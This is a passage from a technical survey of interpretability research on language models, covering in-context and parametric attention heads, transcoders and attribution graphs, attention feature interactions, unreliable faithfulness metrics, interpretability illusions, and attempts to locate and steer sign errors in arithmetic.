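ReDeEP treats a conflict between prompt and memory as a contest between copying heads and remembering FFNs. But Yu and colleagues had already found a head that favours memorised answers, and later work found many more. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, sorted the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B into two groups. They traced each answer's logit backwards through the network, which gives every head a share that includes its indirect effects, and then calculated for each head

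difference = average share with a false context − average share without a context

In the first case, the answer comes from the context. In the second, the model answers correctly from memory. The 100 heads with the highest values are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads.

In Llama, removing 20 heads from either group lowered a score for correct answers on the kind of question where that group should matter most. The drop ranged from 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and the type of context, while removing random heads had almost no effect. Removing parametric heads hardly affected answers from the context, but removing in-context heads also harmed answers from memory, probably because some in-context heads process the question itself. The two groups are therefore not independent, and in-context heads do more than copy from a document.

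Parametric heads carry learned information about particular people. The researchers saved these heads' outputs from a prompt about one person and inserted them into a question about another. Llama then gave the first person's attribute 38.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% for random heads. Results for Mistral and Gemma were similar.

This rules out a clean division in which attention heads copy from the prompt and FFNs supply learned facts, but it doesn't show that the heads store those facts. The heads may only move information that FFNs added at the subject tokens, as in the three-step account of recall. Kahardipraja and colleagues studied only attention and left its interaction with FFNs as an open question. They also counted only positive contributions, so their method would miss heads that suppress predictions, such as L10H7.

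Much of the competition at the last position may therefore be between attention heads that bring "Paris" from the false sentence and heads that bring "Seattle" from the subject, where FFNs helped produce it. FFNs at the last position can then strengthen either answer, as they did in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B.

The heads that retrieve text from the context may be enough to tell whether an answer came from the context or the model's memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only these heads' outputs, using prompts with false contexts, where the answer itself reveals its source. The classifier scored between 0.94 and 0.98 in the three models (0.5 is chance). When the context and the model's memory agree, the answer doesn't reveal its source, so it is harder to check whether the classifier is right.

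## Tracing predictions through learned features

Most of the experiments so far study a whole head, a whole FFN or a single neuron. But the same FFN helps to predict cities, verbs and lines of code, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are directions in a model's activations that ideally each correspond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or the word "digital". Sparse autoencoders are one way to find them.

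### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder can find a "Dallas" feature in an FFN's input and a "Texas" feature in its output, but it doesn't show how the FFN computes one from the other. That computation involves thousands of neurons and a nonlinear function.

A transcoder learns to imitate the step itself. It computes its features f from the FFN's input x as a sparse autoencoder does, but uses them to predict the FFN's output m instead of x:

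m ≈ f W_dec + b_dec

To train a transcoder, researchers run the model on a large amount of text, save the FFN's inputs and outputs, and adjust the transcoder's weights to reduce the squared error in its predictions of the outputs. A penalty keeps most entries of f at zero, so only a few features are active at a time. The transcoder is a kind of FFN, usually much wider than the original.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In their version, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate output vector for the FFN in that layer and for every later one. The prediction for the FFN in layer l is

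m̂(l) = f(1) W(1→l) + f(2) W(2→l) + … + f(l) W(l→l)

where f(1) holds the activations of the features in layer 1, and so on.

This design helps when a model strengthens the same concept in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder represented them all in layer 1. The result is easier to read but less useful for locating a computation, because a feature in layer 1 may represent what FFNs in much later layers compute.

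The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

### From a replacement model to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues first replaced all the FFNs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder and let attention run as usual. The most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with a confidence below 80%, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions. Small errors in one layer also change the input to the next and can build up.

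To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore fix the replacement model's attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. They also add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the FFN's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected model then gives exactly the original logits, even if the transcoder is useless, because the error terms make up for whatever it gets wrong.

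With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s. The weight w(s→t) adds up all the paths from the output vectors of s to the input vector of t, through the residual stream and through the heads' OV circuits. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3 to a "say Austin" feature. If all other contributions add up to 1, the total input is 4, and "say Austin" is active if this exceeds its threshold.

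An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. An arrow from a feature to a logit shows the feature's direct logit attribution. The remaining arrows show how the feature became active, which direct logit attribution leaves out. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers use an automatic pruning step to keep only the most influential parts and group similar features by hand. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

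### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model continues with "Austin". The model could do this in two steps, by first recalling that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

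The graph contains both an indirect route from "Dallas" to "Austin", through "Texas", and a direct one. On the indirect route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and capital features then promote "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original model. They had labelled and grouped the features beforehand, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

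In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and saved the California features. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and inserted the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model would not produce this answer. The suppression tests are weaker evidence, because they set features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is a larger change than removing them.

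The experiment shows that the model uses an intermediate representation of Texas, but not which component stores the link between Dallas and Texas. The weight of the arrow from Dallas to Texas includes paths through attention heads, so a head's OV circuit could supply part of the link.

Ameisen and colleagues found a similar combination of routes when the 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Features for "sport" promoted basketball, football and other sports, while features for Michael Jordan promoted basketball in particular. Suppressing either group strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other group. This fits the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, in which separate contributions from the subject and the relation favour the same answer. Some "Michael Jordan" features also had direct arrows to "basketball", so attention heads carried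 their effect to the output without passing through another FFN.

FFN features can also contribute to calculations. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. The second set included features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promoted sums ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

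### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs show what information moved through the attention heads, but not why the heads attended where they did. For example, the model continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended there because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before, which is the main part of the induction mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are essentially useless for many prompts of this kind. Their interventions also kept the attention weights fixed, so they could not reveal effects on where the heads attend.

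Using such a graph to compare FFNs with attention would be a mistake, because FFN features appear as labeled nodes while attention heads appear only as part of the arrows.

Error terms cause a different problem, because researchers cannot trace a path back past one. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens. For one example prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. In another example, Claude refused a prompt that used scrambled letters to ask for malware. Almost every node at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

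Even without large errors, the transcoder might reach the right output in a different way from the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes to the corrected replacement model and the original, then comparing the effects. The effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about steps between nearby layers than about long chains of steps.

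Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even for those prompts they explain only a small part of what the model does.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the missing explanation of attention. An attention score depends on the residual vectors at two positions. If both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. A feature with direction d_r and activation p at the query position, and one with direction d_s and activation q at the key position, contribute

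p q d_r (W_Q W_Kᵀ) d_sᵀ / √k

where k is again the length of the queries and keys. Further terms cover constant biases and the parts of the vectors that no feature explains. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 such pairs, so the researchers look at the largest ones.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carry each arrow. With transcoders, the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow spans only one layer. This explains the FFNs less well, because the arrows no longer bypass the FFNs' nonlinear functions.

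In the "Aunt Sally" example, the copying heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" stopped the copying, and the model predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change about 3–10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the attention of the other heads constant, which suggests that those heads had been compensating for the change, as in the hydra effect.

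The result was more limited for a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, which Claude answered with option B, 1945. The graph showed that Claude selected the option using heads that responded to "correct answer" features there and carried "B" to the answer. But error terms obscured how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, so its recall of the fact was not fully explained.

Another example is more relevant to whether attention stores facts. When Claude had to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended more strongly when the query represented "yellow" and the key represented "banana". Other heads did so for "red" and "banana". Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that the model first recalled the banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question. The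 link between bananas and yellow may therefore be partly in the weights that determine attention. However, FFNs might already have added the colour to the vector at "banana", so that the heads only had to detect the match.

The method explains the attention scores before the softmax. Since positions compete for attention, a full explanation would also have to cover why the head did not attend elsewhere, and researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues instead proposed looking for small, interpretable subspaces in which queries and keys match.

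### Open tools and results from 2026

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a model of 9 billion parameters would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. Researchers can avoid some of this work by using shared transcoders and software. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that builds attribution graphs for open models and lets users change features to test them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for cross-layer transcoders and cites several other open implementations, along with a replication study by the interpretability company Goodfire on a simple mechanism that was already known. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses ordinary transcoders to extend the method to models that also process images.

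Transcoders are still improving, but they leave much of the computation unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers instead of fixing it for each one. On 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617, meaning that about 38% of the influence on the output still came from error terms.

Some researchers now doubt that learned features are necessary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that a model's own neurons are sparse and can be described concisely. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons, even after the researchers removed the neurons' weaker activations.

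Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking a complete account of models' mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that the team had long pursued this goal by splitting models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting problems that don't appear in a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

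*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that translates activations into text. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation vector in words, and another learns to rebuild the vector from the description. For the Space Needle prompt, a description of the activation at the last position might mention Seattle, but it would not identify which heads or FFNs added that information.

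## Whether locating a component explains a prediction

To call an FFN "responsible" for the answer "Seattle" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Contribution: the FFN's output raised the logit of "Seattle" | Direct logit attribution (DLA) on that run |
| Dependence: without the FFN, the model would be less likely to answer "Seattle" | Ablation or patching, including joint removal of components that could stand in for one another |
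| Storage: the FFN's weights hold the link between the building and the city | A test in which the link moves with the weights, such as putting old FFN weights into a retrained model |
| Control: changing the FFN changes the answer as intended | An intervention on new prompts, with a check on answers that should stay the same |

A component can pass one of these tests and fail another. A head that carries the city from "Needle" to "of" contributes to the answer but doesn't have to store it. Self-repair can hide the model's dependence on a component that contributes a lot, and rank-one edits can change an answer even when applied to layers where causal tracing finds little effect.

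### One wrong sign in a long calculation

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, November 2026) measured contribution, dependence and control in the same models. It studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one of these, Qwen-2.5-72B got 323 instead of 83.

The two tasks were determinants of 4×4 matrices, which require adding and subtracting many products, and integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign each time it is used. The models were Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. There were 3,253 cases, some with errors and some without. The researchers used 1,000 of them to choose layers and kept the rest for testing. They replayed each model's own solution up to the sign in question and measured the lead, which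 is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign.

Measured with the logit lens, the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70–100% of clear cases, depending on the model and task. This is only a rough location, since the last quarter of Qwen's layers contains 20 of them. Direct logit attribution (DLA) then narrowed the search to a few late feed-forward layers.

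On Qwen's determinant errors, the wrong sign led the correct one by 5.19 on average. Removing the most influential attention head, in layer 77 (counting from 0), lowered this lead by 0.17 and corrected none of 147 errors. The FFN ablations removed only the part of the output along the sign direction, which is the unembedding column for "−" minus the one for "+". Ablating the most influential single FFN this way lowered the lead by 0.46. Ablating five late FFNs together lowered it by 2.52 and corrected 24 errors, compared with about 2 errors for random sets of five layers. The head's effect on the lead was therefore less than 7% of the five FFNs' joint effect.

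That comparison is between one head and five FFNs. Agarwal and colleagues did not remove heads jointly across layers in Qwen, Llama or Phi, reasoning that single heads had no effect to add up. But Qwen's FFNs also looked unimportant one at a time and mattered together, and heads could be redundant in the same way. They zeroed all the attention in Qwen's layer 77, which corrected no errors, but did not test the other layers this way.

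The researchers did test heads jointly in Gemma, and the results were different. Some heads in layer 60 had direct shares of about zero. Yet on integration by parts, removing one of them lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.45, and removing another raised it by 0.51, so these heads must act through later components. Removing all the heads that pushed towards the wrong sign lowered the lead by 0.80 and flipped 5 of 73 signs, while ablating the five FFNs lowered it by 0.91 and also flipped 5. The researchers still rank the FFNs well ahead, but they do so by comparing the heads' average over all cases with the FFNs' average over cases that started with a large lead.

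The reverse was true of Phi. On determinants, a head in layer 36 had a direct share of 2.89, larger than any FFN's, but removing it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and a repeat of the test found no effect.

### Why finding the site did not give control

To change the sign, the researchers subtracted the sign direction d, scaled to length 1, from the activation h at two late layers:

h → h − α(h · d)d

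Setting α = 1 removes the component along d, while α = 3, used for the results below, reverses and doubles it. The table shows results for determinants. "Joint ablation" is the change in lead from ablating the five FFNs together, and the last two columns show how often steering turned a minus into a plus.

| Model | Errors peaking in the last quarter | Joint ablation | Wrong minus signs flipped | Correct minus signs flipped |
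|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | −1.24 | 39% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | −0.32 | 34% | 63% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | −0.19 | 3% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | −4.25 | 35% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | −2.52 | 28% | 42% |

Neither the location nor the ablation result predicts how well steering works. Phi has the highest share of late peaks but hardly responds to steering. Ablating the chosen FFNs barely affects Mistral, yet steering works about as well on it as on Llama.

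Phi's wrong answers are hard to change partly because the wrong sign had a median lead of 17.8 logits, and the intervention lowered that lead by an average of 8.8. Another reason is that about 15 late layers contribute to writing the sign. But Phi is a weaker example than the paper's title suggests, because ablating random sets of five layers lowered the lead by 2.70, far more than ablating the chosen set did. The paper shows that Phi's chosen FFNs contribute to the prediction, but not that the model depends on them.

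In the other four models, steering turned a larger share of correct minus signs into errors than the share of wrong signs it repaired, because the direction represents "minus" whether or not a minus sign is correct. The same late layers write the sign in correct and incorrect solutions. Copying average activations from correct solutions into incorrect ones repaired almost nothing. The researchers had found where the model writes the sign, but the reason it writes the wrong one must lie elsewhere, probably in the input to those layers.

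As a control, the researchers subtracted a random direction of the same size, which flipped 1 of 923 signs. This result offers limited reassurance because a random direction is almost at right angles to d, so it hardly affects the difference between the two logits. Subtracting enough of d in a late layer, however, will lower the minus logit almost by definition.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the type of mechanism predicts how well steering can control it. Some of Qwen's late FFNs are "stamps", which push towards a minus sign regardless of what the model is writing, while another late FFN opposes them. Llama's late FFNs are "amplifiers", which strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. Steering should therefore work better on stamps than on amplifiers. But on both tasks it flipped a larger share of Llama's wrong minus signs than of Qwen's (81% against 37% on integration by parts).

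### Several explanations for one network

Even a successful causal test may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to check every possibility. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can get the same results through different intermediate steps, by computing either "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

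The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent ways to assign logical operations to the neurons of each. They then started from two candidate algorithms, looked for places where the network might carry them out, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A match counted as perfect only if changing a step in the algorithm always gave the same result as changing the matching neurons.

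The disagreement is probably smaller than the numbers imply, because two circuits that differ by one spare connection count separately. The network is also tiny and has no attention. Training it on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so a language model, which uses its weights for many tasks, may have fewer of them. But larger networks had more explanations, and in one trained on handwritten digits, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

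Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions. If the aim is only to predict or control a model, two circuits that do this equally well may both be acceptable. The comparison is too favorable to the circuits, though, because the two formulations are provably equivalent, while circuits that agree on every test so far may disagree on the next one.

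Researchers usually judge a language model circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's logit difference that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. The indirect object circuit scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement with other reasonable settings in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the median score to well over 100%. Replacing ablated activations with ones from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations produced scores below zero, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

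Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 67%, but averaging the two percentages gives 125%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average can include many poor matches. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports extreme faithfulness scores, with 348% for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 7% for one in a Gemma model.

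Miller and colleagues also tested a small transformer compiled from a program, so they knew its exact algorithm. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every text. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, which suggests that the connection belongs to the circuit, but replacing its value with the one from another text changes nothing, which suggests that it doesn't. Both results are correct because the two ablations test different things, so a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which ablation produced it.

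### A patch that opens an unused path

Patching can also be more precise than the model's own mechanism. Instead of replacing a component's whole activation, researchers can replace only its value along one direction, in the hope of finding where the model represents a single piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units:

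hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 2 × second unit + third unit

The third unit carries the input x to the output. The first unit also holds x but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run with input 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although the third unit, which normally carries the input, hasn't changed. The patch activates the dormant second unit because the disconnected first unit differs between the two runs.

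In GPT-2 Small, an FFN has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of length 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. On the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues searched one FFN for a direction that encodes which name came first. Patching along it reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching all the neurons increased the difference by 8%. In the residual stream, by contrast, patching a direction and patching the whole vector both reversed the model's preference in more than half the cases. Makelov and colleagues also show that a rank-one edit can activate a normally inactive path, which may help explain the mismatch between editing and tracing.

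In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov's group trained and evaluated its patches. According to Méloux's summary, they also argue that such explanations remain useful because they predict and control behaviour.

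The toy network partly supports the objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, after a change of coordinates in the network's hidden layer, the "illusory" direction takes the role of the real one. They reply that a similar change in a transformer would have to mix separate components, such as an FFN and the residual stream. Wu and colleagues seem right that a working patch is enough to support a claim about control, but the failure of the full patch is strong evidence that this FFN doesn't normally carry the name's position.

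### Separate places for knowledge and reasoning

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) reported that early and middle layers support recall and deeper layers support reasoning. Disabling components linked to recall lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling components linked to reasoning lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%.

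This double contrast is the right test, but the evidence is limited. With 30 prompts of each type, a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five questions. The abstract mentions three model families, but the experiments described use only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The layers consistently classed as reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18, while the recall layers ranged from 3 to 25. This pattern does not fit well with a division into early recall and late reasoning. One sample reasoning question states that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, so a model could answer it by copying "Europe" from the prompt.

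A larger study, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), found less of a division between knowledge and reasoning. It tested 16 models on 24 benchmarks and examined the internal activity of a few of the models. In the lowest layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number of residual vector entries close to zero did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Adding the word "Answer:" to every question considerably changed how the benchmarks compared, so the measure depended heavily on how the text ended.

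Wang and colleagues found that, before the model began to answer, simple classifiers could identify the right option more easily on two knowledge benchmarks than on two reasoning ones. This could be because, on reasoning questions, the model has no answer to detect until it has written out its reasoning. The contrast was also uneven. In Qwen, the classifier beat a constant guess by 0.69 on one knowledge benchmark but by only 0.22 on the other, compared with 0.18 on a logic benchmark. The researchers ran no ablations and claim only associations.

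Neither study shows that FFNs handle knowledge while attention handles reasoning. The sign errors count against such a split, because in those errors FFNs contribute heavily to writing a step in a calculation.

### Predictions that can fail

The best argument for attribution is that new experiments can refute its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues fixed their predictions and pass marks before testing the held-out cases, and 23 of 29 came true, including the prediction that steering would hardly affect Phi. The predictions drew on earlier cases from the same models, so their success is evidence that the patterns recur on new problems, but not that they extend to new models. Four of the six failures were in Gemma, and the paper is inconsistent about which Gemma layers were fixed in advance.

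The account of Qwen's stamps led to a more specific prediction. If certain FFNs always push towards minus, weakening that push should not turn a plus into a minus. Consistent with this, steering flipped none of 104 wrong plus signs in the determinant task and none of 29 correct ones. The account also raised the question of whether instruction tuning created the stamps. One of the two was already present in the base version of Qwen, so instruction tuning did not create that one.

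Attribution has sometimes given better control as well. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why seven models make mistakes when closing one to four nested parentheses in code. They projected the output of each head and of selected FFN neurons through the unembedding and looked for components that favoured the right number of closing parentheses. In CodeLlama-7b, one head was right almost 100% of the time, but the full model was right 96% of the time because less reliable components sometimes outweighed that head.

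Rai and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable components by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Accuracy on the parentheses prompts rose from 0% to around 100% in some models, without harming their general coding ability, and a similar intervention improved arithmetic by up to about 20%. The parentheses prompts all followed one simple template, which made the models unusually easy to steer on this task. But the researchers did not need to know how each component computed its output. The components they strengthened favoured different tokens on different prompts, whereas subtracting the sign direction makes minus less likely even when minus is correct.
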